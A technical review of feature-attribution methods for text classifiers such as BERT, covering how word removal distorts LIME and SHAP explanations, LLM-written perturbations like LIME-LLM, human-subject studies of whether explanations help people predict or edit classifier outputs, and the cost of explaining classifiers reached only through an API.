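To separate the two causes, one can remove the same words in different ways. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, did this with BERT and its successor RoBERTa on SST-2 and SNLI, training ten copies of each model. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random and compared five methods:

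- cutting the words out, so that the text becomes shorter;
- putting the mask marker from BERT's pretraining in their place;
- setting their input vectors to zero;
- leaving them in place but blocking all attention to them;
- averaging the prediction over replacements that a language model suggests.

Blocking attention and replacing words with the mask token preserved accuracy best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over replacements was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method.

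Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar text. That works for the first four methods, which remove the same information, but is doubtful for the fifth, which fills the gap using a language model. If the model completes "The film was ___" with "great", the new sentence is natural, and the classifier is right to change its answer.

Some invented probabilities show how the choice affects one word's score. Suppose a classifier gives "A slow start, but not bad at all" a 0.70 probability of being positive:

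| What happens to "bad" | End of the new text | Probability of "positive" | Score for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | "but not at all" | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| Masked | "but not ___ at all" | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Replaced by "good" | "but not good at all" | 0.05 | +0.65 |
| Replaced by "boring" | "but not boring at all" | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Each score is an accurate comparison between two texts. The scores differ because the second text changes from one score to the next, as Lopardo and colleagues' formula for one attention layer also predicts.

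Masking has its own problem, because fine-tuning usually includes no masked texts. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves only the mask marker, so every explanation depends on the model's output for an input that was absent from fine-tuning. The random starting weights and the training settings largely determine that output, so explanations would reflect these factors, while people expect them to reflect what the model learned from the data.

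Hase and colleagues accept that the altered text caused the change in the model's output, so their complaint is subtler than a claim that the explanation is false. It applies when someone wants to know how a spam filter, for example, treats ordinary messages. Someone who wants to know how the filter reacts to garbled messages should still test it on them.

### Repairing the classifier or its outputs

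Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on altered texts too. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label but most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words.

Retraining BERT also changed the results of faithfulness tests. For each SNLI text, Hase and colleagues tried keeping random sets of words, between 5 and 50% of the text, and recorded the set that best preserved the prediction. With ordinary BERT models, these fragments had an average sufficiency of −1.5 points, so the model was slightly more confident than on the full text. With the retrained models, sufficiency was 15.4 points. A search can therefore usually find a fragment on which an ordinary BERT is about as confident as on the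 full text, but this may reflect how the model reacts to fragments more than the evidence in the text.

Retraining requires access to the weights, and the resulting explanations describe a new classifier instead of the one already in use. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the classifier unchanged and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, learns a matrix W and a vector b that turn the raw class scores z for an altered text into Wz + b, so that the predicted label matches the one for the full text as often as possible. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model much larger than BERT, on two sets of medical exam questions.

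MCal can correct a general drift towards one class, but it probably can't improve a ranking of words much. When there are two classes and LIME is fitted to the log odds, a correction that shifts and rescales them multiplies all of LIME's coefficients by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The evidence that MCal improves explanations comes from brain scans, not text.

### When the replacement is too predictable

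The method that averages over replacements is called input marginalization. Its score for a word is

log odds of f(x) − log odds of Σ_w p(w) f(x with w)

where f(x) is the classifier's probability for the original text and p(w) is the probability that BERT, used as a language model, gives to word w in the gap. Pham and colleagues found a flaw in this design. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The average therefore consists almost entirely of the original text and can differ from f(x) by at most 0.0003. "Hot" gets a score near zero even if the classifier relies on it. When Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights three times, the scores of such words stayed near zero.

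The problem is common, because BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 49% of the time on SST and 65% on MultiRC. Earlier work had reported that input marginalization beat simpler methods. Pham and colleagues traced this result to the test, which replaced words with BERT's suggestions, as input marginalization itself does. On SST-2, input marginalization was the best of four methods under that test but the worst when the test deleted words instead. Plain deletion was then the best.

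Comprehensiveness and sufficiency delete words, so in principle they share this bias. LIME deletes words too, which may partly explain its lead over gradients in DeYoung and colleagues' results.

Replacement looked more useful for LIME, which alters many words at once. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill all the gaps in LIME's samples. They then removed the top-ranked words from the training texts, trained new classifiers on what remained, and measured how far accuracy fell. By this test, the filled version of LIME was slightly but consistently better at finding informative words. It matched human markings slightly less well, with an F1 of 0.557 against 0.568.

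For longer texts, Rychener and colleagues suggest removing whole sentences, which keeps the remaining text grammatical and leaves far fewer combinations to try. Their passages averaged about 138 words but only five sentences. In a test of whether an explanation finds the sentence that answers a question, their method scored 88.6 with ten altered texts, and LIME scored 58.0 with a hundred. The comparison favours their method, since LIME had to score every word and then add up the scores in each sentence. Sentence scores can't show which word mattered, and they are useless for a one-sentence review.

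### Different samples, different explanations

A second problem is that LIME's coefficients are noisy when it uses too few samples, even if every altered text is natural. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured this on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT without changing the models or the texts. They ran LIME with 1,000 to 7,000 samples and compared the explanations with those from the default of 5,000. The mean similarity was 71.5% on IMDB reviews and 82.0% and 84.0% on two other datasets.

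On IMDB, even a slight change in the number of samples changed the explanations considerably below about 4,000 samples, but they were more stable above that. These averages don't include a baseline from a second run at 5,000 samples with a different random seed, so they don't show how much the default explanations would vary between runs.

Burger and colleagues note that longer texts need more samples, but leave the source of the instability open. Ordinary regression theory suggests part of the answer. If each word is present in half the samples, the standard error of its coefficient is roughly

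2σ / √n

where n is the number of samples and σ is the typical error of the linear fit. With σ = 0.2, this gives 0.013 for 1,000 samples and 0.006 for 5,000. In a review of several hundred words, most words probably have effects smaller than that, so their order is largely random. Interactions between words make the problem worse, because everything that the additive surrogate can't fit adds to σ.

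Mardaoui and Garreau used shorter reviews, which may explain why simple models looked stable at 5,000 samples in their experiments. Lai and colleagues used fewer samples, so sampling noise may account for some of the disagreement they found between LIME's top words for BERT and those for an SVM.

More samples don't cure unnatural text, because LIME's limiting coefficients still describe the classifier's behaviour on fragments.

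In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to test whether explanations stay stable when the wording changes. They replaced each word with a dictionary synonym with 20% probability and computed a stability score before and after. For BERT on SST-2, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.021). RoBERTa's score fell from 0.200 to 0.179.

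However, the score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of *different* texts with the same label, not between those of a text and its paraphrase. Two favourable reviews can praise a film for unrelated reasons, so a value near 0.1 is not evidence of unstable explanations. The drop shows that the synonyms made explanations within a class less alike, but not how much any one explanation changed. Sakib and colleagues also limited SHAP to 100 evaluations per text and acknowledge that the score includes noise from the explainer.

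### Letting a language model write the altered texts

Recent fixes use large language models to write fluent alternatives. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write new versions of the text, guided by the classifier's predictions. These versions can contain words that the original lacks, and the procedure ensures that the classifier assigns each class to at least one of them. Deleting words from a very negative review, by contrast, may never produce a positive one, leaving LIME with little information about what separates the classes.

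However, a paraphrase changes many things at once. If "A slow start, but not bad at all" becomes "It takes a while to get going, yet it's decent", a change in the prediction could come from any of the new words or from the new tone.

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, try to keep the fluency and restore control. Their method works in four steps:

1. Choose which words to replace. All others must stay exactly as they are.
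2. Have a language model fill the gaps. In half the texts it must preserve the predicted label, and in the other half it must try to change it, without using synonyms of important words.
3. Send the new texts to the classifier.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which original words remain, giving more weight to texts that are closer to the original in wording and meaning.

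They explained BERT-base classifiers on 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain (social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal) and CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 altered versions of each text. The scores are ROC-AUCs, which measure how well the explanations rank words marked by human annotators above unmarked words, so 0.5 is again chance.

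| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

On SST-2, the lead over integrated gradients is only 0.016, though a reliable lead would be impressive because the method has no access to the weights. Annotators marked about three words per text, or about 150 in the 50 texts, so each score has a rough standard error of 0.025. The SST-2 score also depends on which language model fills the gaps. Using GPT-4.1 instead of Claude lowered it to 0.578, well below integrated gradients, and using Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.682.

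*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, cites this dependence as its reason for leaving out methods that fill gaps with generated images. It blocks attention to the removed parts instead.

On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the top-ranked words are right, integrated gradients beat LIME-LLM by 0.483 to 0.425 on SST-2 and was very slightly ahead on HateXplain. LIME-LLM kept its lead on CoLA.

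Mihaila and colleagues describe greater agreement with annotators as an improvement in fidelity, but this agreement measures plausibility. They also kept only texts that BERT had classified correctly, where its reasons are most likely to resemble a person's. A method that always gave sensible human explanations would therefore score well, even though it would fail to explain the errors that people most need to understand.

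The markings for SST-2 and CoLA were also not fully independent of language models, because an earlier Claude model proposed them and two people then checked them. People made the HateXplain markings, so LIME-LLM's lead there is more persuasive.

### Why plain LIME scored below chance

The largest claimed gain over LIME, 135% on CoLA, is measured against LIME's score of 0.255. Mihaila and colleagues explain that broken sentences provide "no signal" when the task is to judge grammar. But without a signal, LIME would rank words at random and score about 0.5, close to the 0.544 scored by Partition SHAP, which also removes words. LIME's ranking did contain a signal, because it systematically placed the marked words below the others.

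One possible reason is that LIME's scores referred to the wrong class. By default, its software explains the class numbered 1. In CoLA that class is "acceptable", and in the usual numbering of HateXplain it is "normal". The experiment used only unacceptable sentences from CoLA and only hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, so the words responsible for those labels would get negative scores and the lowest ranks. On SST-2, where half the texts were positive, the error would affect only the negative ones and leave a score near 0.5.

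This matches all three results for LIME, but it remains a guess because Mihaila and colleagues don't say which class they used. If it is right, reversing the scores would raise LIME to 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, above LIME-LLM on both. Mihaila and colleagues also give 0.75 as LIME's default kernel width, although the default for text is 25. The claimed gains over LIME need to be measured against a new baseline before anyone relies on them.

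### What a fluent replacement adds

LIME-LLM's design makes it hard to tell the classifier's behaviour from the language model's choices. The method tends to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Suppose the classifier reacts only to "slow" in the review "A dull and slow film". To change the label, the language model might write "A thrilling and brisk film". The prediction flips because "slow" is gone, but "dull" is gone too. If the two words usually disappear together, the linear model divides the credit between them, and readers will find the result sensible. With 20 altered texts and sentences of about 20 words, the linear model has roughly one sample per coefficient, too few to separate words that vary together.

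Replacing a word instead of deleting it can keep the text fluent, but it also adds new evidence. Deleting "bad" from "not bad at all" tests what happens without the word, although the remaining text is broken English. Replacing "bad" with "good" tests how the classifier distinguishes the two words after "not". This helps someone who wants to know what would change the label, but it can't show how much "bad" contributed by itself, because part of the change in the output comes from "good".

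## What explanations let people do with a CNN, a linear model and BERT

Mihaila and colleagues compared explanations with words that people had marked. Other researchers give people explanations and measure what they can then do, such as predict a classifier's answer or change it. Success at these tasks doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation shows. But most people want an explanation so that they can use it, and these experiments test directly whether they can.

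### Nine methods and three tasks for one CNN

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested explanations of their CNN with the extra hidden layer. Crowd workers (367 of them) answered questions about Amazon reviews, and 121 graduates and postgraduate students answered questions about scientific abstracts. The nine methods were LIME, Grad-CAM-Text, the decision trees, word and phrase versions of both layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a related method called DeepLIFT, and two baselines that picked words or phrases at random. There were three tasks:

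- Spot the worse model: participants saw a text that two CNNs had put in the same class, with the evidence for each CNN highlighted, and chose the more reasonable one. The worse CNN had trained too briefly (on reviews) or on too narrow a set of topics (on abstracts).
- Guess the class: participants saw only the top three words or phrases, without the text. The right answer was the class the CNN had confidently predicted, even if the CNN was wrong.
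- Settle an uncertain case: participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and the evidence for and against, again without the text, and guessed the true class.

A confident right answer earned the method 1 point and a hesitant one 0.5. Wrong answers cost the same amounts. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. These are the average scores:

| Method | Worse model: reviews | Worse model: abstracts | Guess class: reviews | Guess class: abstracts | Uncertain: reviews | Uncertain: abstracts |
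|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

People guessed the class best from LIME's explanations, although LIME doesn't use the internal workings of the CNN. Its lead over the two methods built for CNNs was statistically significant on the abstracts but not on the reviews. It also did nearly as well on misclassified texts as on correctly classified ones. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME finds words whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class, and that in an accurate model those words tend to be related to the class.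 Such words help people guess the class. A method that ignored the CNN's calculation and listed any words typical of the predicted class would also score well, so the result shows that LIME justifies predictions convincingly but doesn't show that it describes them correctly.

No method helped people much in spotting the worse model. On the reviews, none did significantly better than random words, and the crowd workers hardly agreed with one another. In an earlier study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people chose well between two newsgroup classifiers, but one of those relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". A CNN that was trained too briefly may not make such an obvious mistake. Participants also tended to prefer the model with more highlighted evidence, and some rated phrases lower if they ran across a full stop.

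In the uncertain cases, participants mostly accepted the prediction. LIME's scores on the reviews were +0.50 when the CNN was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, which nearly cancel out. LRP with phrases did best on the abstracts. The CNN gave one abstract a 48% probability of being physics and only 7% of being computer science, but the evidence LRP showed for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients", which are phrases from machine learning. The explanation helped because this evidence supported the prediction so poorly, and the participant confidently and correctly chose computer science.

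### Editing hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) compared a linear model with BERT on the genuine and fake hotel reviews. People can identify the fake ones only about 60% of the time. The linear model, a logistic regression on word counts weighted by each word's rarity, was 87.8% accurate, and BERT was 89.8% accurate. Since participants had little idea which words suggest a review is fake, anything they learned about the classifiers probably came from the experiment.

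The 173 participants were divided into seven groups of about 25. Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each review, they did the following:

1. They guessed whether the classifier would call the review genuine or fake.
2. They saw its answer and its confidence.
3. They had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the confidence fell, and saw the new output after each edit.

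Participants could not change the experience a review described. For example, they could shorten "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent rude staff. During training, most groups also saw the important words highlighted, and the highlights updated as they typed. Nobody saw any explanation during the test, so the results measure what people had learned. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each person saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts.

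The explanation for the logistic regression was its own coefficients. For BERT, one group saw LIME's scores and another saw integrated gradients. Two more groups saw the coefficients of a linear "student", a word-count model trained to imitate BERT. One of these two groups also received a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each class. To build the student, Arora and colleagues collected another 13,700 hotel reviews and fitted it to BERT's labels for them. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of these reviews.

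| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses (%) | Confidence reduction in training (points) | Confidence reduction at test (points) | Labels flipped at test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Logistic regression, coefficients | 54.5 | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
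| BERT, student's coefficients | 60.5 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| BERT, student's coefficients and cue words | 55.7 | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, not even the exact coefficients of the linear model. To predict the linear model's answer, a person would have to remember the coefficients and add them up over a whole review. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on property prices in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight. Lowering a classifier's confidence takes less knowledge, since knowing a few words and the direction of their effects may be enough.

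The editing results are less certain than the averages suggest. Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of each explanation with a regression that accounted for differences between the sets of test reviews. For the logistic regression classifier, the estimated gain at test was 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0. The paper's text reports a gain of 3.0 points, significant at the 5% level, but its table marks the gain as significant only at the 10% level. The interval includes zero, which agrees with the table, so the gain is better described as suggestive.

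The estimated gain of 5.0 points from the student's coefficients without the cue words could also be chance, since its interval runs from −0.7 to 10.7. LIME's apparent harm, a loss of 2.9 points, could easily be chance too. At test, only the group with the cue words did clearly better than the group without explanations, by 14.3 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9.

Participants acted on the highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the top 20% of highlighted words 67% of the time with LIME, 51% with integrated gradients and 47% with the student. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words the other two methods highlighted. This may be because LIME measures the effects of words in fragments, while participants changed a few words in complete reviews.

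### Why the linear student helped

Arora and colleagues conclude that associations from a simple student model can give people useful insights into BERT. This doesn't show that simple explanations work best. LIME also explains BERT with a linear model, so linearity doesn't distinguish the student from LIME, and the two differ in at least two other ways.

The student is global, meaning it gives a word the same weight in every review. Someone who sees "my" highlighted several times in training as a sign of a fake review can apply that to a new review. LIME fits a new set of weights for each review, so the same word may look important in one and irrelevant in the next. A test without highlights measures knowledge that carries over to new texts, so it favours global explanations. It doesn't show which method best explains why BERT gave a particular review its label.

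The student also learned from BERT's predictions on complete, naturally written reviews, while LIME learned from its predictions on fragments. Since BERT can behave quite differently on fragments, this may matter as much as the difference between global and local explanations.

The cue-word group also had the advantage of receiving more information. Highlights can mark only words already in the review, so they mainly show what to remove, while the list also suggests what to add. At test, about 18% of this group's insertions and 17% of its deletions involved cue words. A list of 40 words is probably also easier to memorize or write down than a pattern spread across 20 reviews.

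No group received a similar list made from LIME or integrated gradients, for example by averaging each word's score over thousands of reviews. Such a group would show whether people need a student model or just a good list. A comparison with a student trained on fragments would separate the effect of natural text from that of a global explanation.

The student predicted BERT's label incorrectly for roughly one review in eight. By Rudin's standard that makes it a poor explanation, and anyone with one of those reviews would get false reasons. An error rate this size does little harm when the goal is to learn which words usually influence BERT. Hotel reviews may also be an unusually easy case, since the logistic regression was only two points less accurate than BERT. On short film-review sentences, where BERT's lead is much larger, a word-count student would probably reproduce less of BERT's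 behavior.

The experiment doesn't show that people understood the linear model better than BERT. At test, the exact coefficients of the logistic regression raised the confidence reduction by about 3 points, while the approximate student for BERT raised it by about 5. This comparison is loose because the two classifiers may spread their confidence differently. The skill measured in the experiment would also be useful to writers of fake reviews, and a website that published its 40 cue words would be telling them what to avoid.

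### Learning to recognize fake reviews

Explanations can also serve as teaching material. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the same hotel reviews to test whether explanations help people recognize fake ones. Answers counted as correct if they matched the true label, not the classifier's prediction, so participants could do well without understanding the classifier. Each of the three experiments had 480 participants.

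The title refers to a word that the linear SVM associated with fake reviews. People who have never stayed at a hotel tend to mention the city instead of specific places. The association makes sense once someone explains this, but the highlights alone don't explain it. In preliminary interviews, all 12 participants who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why particular words were highlighted, and they made up their own reasons.

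In the first experiment, participants took a short tutorial and then judged 20 reviews without help. The tutorials consisted of ten examples with highlights, a list of guidelines from scientific papers, or both. Their accuracy was about 60%, and only two tutorials, the guidelines and a set of randomly chosen examples, were significantly better than no tutorial. Choosing the examples with an algorithm had no measurable benefit.

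The second experiment added highlights during the task. Marking the ten most important words in a single colour made no significant difference, but marking them in red for "fake" and green for "genuine" raised accuracy to about 70%.

The third experiment compared explanations of the SVM with those of a more accurate BERT model. People did best with the SVM's coefficients, worse with LIME's scores for BERT, and worst with BERT's attention weights. All the differences were statistically significant, and a tutorial helped in each case. Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models are better sources of explanations for people, even if a deep model makes better predictions.

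That conclusion is reasonable as practical advice, but the experiment can't show why the SVM's words worked better. The attention weights had no sign, so their highlights had only one colour, which had been of little use in the previous experiment. With red and green highlights, readers can work out what the classifier predicted by counting the words of each colour. The SVM's ten largest weights may reveal its prediction more reliably than LIME's top ten words do for BERT, so some participants may have scored higher by following the SVM, without learning anything about fake reviews. Asking them what they thought the classifier had predicted would have helped to show whether they were following it or learning to spot fake reviews.

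An earlier study shows how strong the pull of a prediction can be. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, deliberately left the signs out of the highlights so as not to reveal the SVM's label, and then added the label openly for some groups:

| What participants saw besides the review | Their accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
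| The SVM's label | 61.9 |
| The label and highlighted words | 72.5 |
| The label and a statement that the SVM is about 87% accurate | 74.6 |

Highlights without a label improved accuracy only slightly. When shown with the label, they had nearly the same effect as telling people that the classifier was good. People followed the label 78.7% of the time when they saw the real highlights, and 73.4% of the time when Lai and Tan highlighted random words instead. Even with random highlights, people followed the label significantly more often than those who saw the label alone. Part of an explanation's effect therefore comes from making a prediction look well founded. Following the label more often improved accuracy because the SVM was much better at the task than the participants. With the real highlights, people followed correct labels slightly more often than incorrect ones, but the difference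 was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the highlights helped them catch errors.

### What people say about explanations and what they can predict

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how useful explanations were and how useful people thought they were. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The text classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, not BERT, and classified film-review sentences with 80.9% accuracy. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to new sentences. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a sentence with the classifier's answer and predicted its answer to an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one.

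Hase and Bansal balanced the sentences so that the classifier was right on half of them. Someone who only judged whether each review was favourable would therefore do no better than chance. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) did not take this precaution. It used samples of 20 texts on which each method was 80 to 90% accurate, so a participant who ignored the explanation and gave the true label would have scored that well.

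For text, LIME raised people's accuracy by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +11, which is too wide to rule out a useful benefit. None of the other four methods clearly improved accuracy either. But in the same study, LIME raised people's accuracy by 11.3 points with a classifier that predicted incomes from a table of personal data, so the method and the test can produce a measurable gain.

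One example shows how explanations can fail on text. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but changed its answer when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced. LIME's explanation of the original sentence had a constant of 0.91 and listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04. The three replaced words were among the five, but a reader couldn't tell from such small weights that replacing them could flip the label. After seeing explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change.

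Even so, LIME received the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7, when participants judged whether an explanation showed why the classifier had given its answer. These ratings did not predict success. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This is a serious problem for studies that only ask people what they think of an explanation, which remain common. For example, *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) turned LIME's top words into short written explanations and asked 30 volunteers to rate them. The paper presents this as a pilot study of whether the explanations seem understandable, and the ratings can show little more than that.

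Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, design explanations around what people expect. They interviewed ten people about the cues they use to recognize fake product reviews, then prompted a language model to use those cues in its explanations. A typical explanation is that a reviewer bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. In a study with 166 participants, people found these explanations more understandable, satisfying and persuasive than words highlighted by LRP.

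This is unsurprising, since most readers can follow a contradiction between two stories more easily than a coloured "it's". But the prompt tells the language model to judge the review for itself and then justify that judgement with the interviewees' cues, so its explanations don't show how a separately trained classifier reached its label. Naveed and colleagues argue that explanations should help people reason and not merely expose a model's internals, and these explanations may well be better as advice to shoppers. Presenting them as the classifier's reasons would still be misleading, especially when the classifier is wrong.

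A more convincing explanation can also make people more confident without making them much better at prediction. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to variations of a question it had already answered. After they read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also settled the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

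People may often prefer to check an answer rather than rely on an explanation of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowd workers judged factual claims with help from an AI system and could open the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly named those documents as the most useful source, whether or not they also saw an explanation or the system was right. Workers who said they relied more on the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents.

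Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now ask a language model to do the predicting. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that the most useful attributions were whole sentences, and that rewriting the top piece of evidence in fluent prose hardly helped, although people rate fluent explanations highly. But language models are doubtful stand-ins for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a strong language model by about 15 points on average and that of a weaker one by about 30, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

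## Explaining a classifier that can only be queried through an API

GPT-4, whose explanations Hong and Roth tested on people, runs on its provider's computers, and customers can use it only through an API. They can turn such a model into a text classifier by sending it a review with an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word." They can't obtain gradients, region formulas or filter traces, but they can still try to explain a prediction by altering the text and querying the classifier again, learning from answers it has already given, or asking it for its reasons.

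### What LIME gets from each kind of answer

LIME fits a linear model to one number per altered text. If the API returns a probability for each label, LIME can directly use the probability of the label being explained.

A language model has no fixed set of labels, however. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and an API may return the logarithms of only the few highest. Suppose that for the example review this list contains "positive" at −0.22 and "negative" at −1.62. The difference, 1.40, is the log odds, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. ("Positive" with a capital letter is a separate token, so the investigator should first add up the probabilities of such variants.)

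If "negative" is missing from the list, its probability is at most that of the last token listed. If "positive" has a probability of 0.998 and the last token 0.0001, the uncertainty hardly affects LIME, which works with probabilities. But the log odds could be anything above 9.2, which is a problem for methods that need them. Log probabilities are also less informative if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the probability of the label then depends on that reasoning. It can be close to 1 even if another run would end with the other label.

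If the API returns only a label, LIME still runs, but it has to use ones and zeros instead of probabilities and can fail to rank the words by importance. The linear classifier from the first section gives "bad" a weight of −1.6, "slow" −0.9 and "not" −0.4, and LIME ranks the three correctly from the classifier's probabilities. When LIME has only the labels, it gives all three words the same coefficient, however many altered texts it uses, because the label changes to "positive" only when all three are missing.

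When an API returns free text, the label has to be extracted from the reply, and some replies don't contain one. For example, a chat model given a fragment such as "slow bad" may reply that the review seems incomplete. Leaving out such replies removes the altered texts least like real reviews, while counting them as "negative" makes every deleted word look like evidence for "positive".

Which of these cases applies depends on the provider, the model and the date, so an investigator has to check the current documentation. Researchers have often had to work with the less informative kinds of output. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, used one of their models through an IBM interface that did not return log probabilities. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, treat yes-or-no answers as the normal output of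 a language model's API.

### What one explanation costs

To explain one prediction on a 200-token review, LIME by default queries the classifier with 5,000 altered versions of the review. These are about half as long on average, so they total about 500,000 input tokens, and a 60-token instruction before each version adds another 300,000. At the rates Valdes Gonzalez reported for prompted models on film reviews, 5,000 calls cost between $4 and $11. The cost here would be somewhat lower because the altered versions are shorter than whole reviews. That is affordable for one disputed decision, but not for every review on a website.

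If only labels come back, an investigator can send each version several times and use the share of "positive" answers as an estimate of the probability. With m samples and a true probability p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / m)

For p = 0.8 and 25 samples, this is 0.08. The 5,000 versions now take 125,000 calls, which would cost $105 to $265 at the same rates.

Repeating each version is a poor way to spend those calls, because LIME doesn't need an accurate probability for any single version. What matters is the standard error of a coefficient, roughly 2σ/√n for n versions. Suppose σ, the typical error of the linear fit, is again 0.2 when the probabilities are exact. A single sampled label adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 if p is 0.8 throughout, and the two sources of error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

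| What the investigator collects | Calls | Standard error of a coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities for 5,000 versions | 5,000 | 0.006 |
| One label for each of 5,000 versions | 5,000 | 0.013 |
| 25 labels for each of 5,000 versions | 125,000 | 0.006 |
| One label for each of 125,000 versions | 125,000 | 0.003 |

Requesting one label for each of about 22,000 different versions would be as precise as the 125,000 calls in the third row. Repeated samples are more useful for checking one particular deletion. It takes about 150 samples of each text to distinguish a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.7 by two standard errors.

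All of this assumes that the answers vary at random according to the model's probabilities. The settings may, for instance, make the model always choose its most probable token, in which case 24 of the 25 calls add nothing and LIME again receives only ones and zeros. Identical answers are hard to interpret even when the settings allow variation. Twenty-five "positive" answers in a row give an estimated standard error of zero, but they are compatible with a true probability as low as 0.89.

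### Larger pieces first

The simplest way to save queries is to score fewer pieces of text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method, MExGen, first scores whole sentences. It then splits the most important sentences into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores the pieces again. Its version of LIME sends a fixed number of queries per piece, for example ten, and alters only a few pieces at a time. At that rate, a review of ten sentences would need 100 queries. Splitting two of the sentences into six phrases each would then give 20 pieces, which would need 200 more queries.

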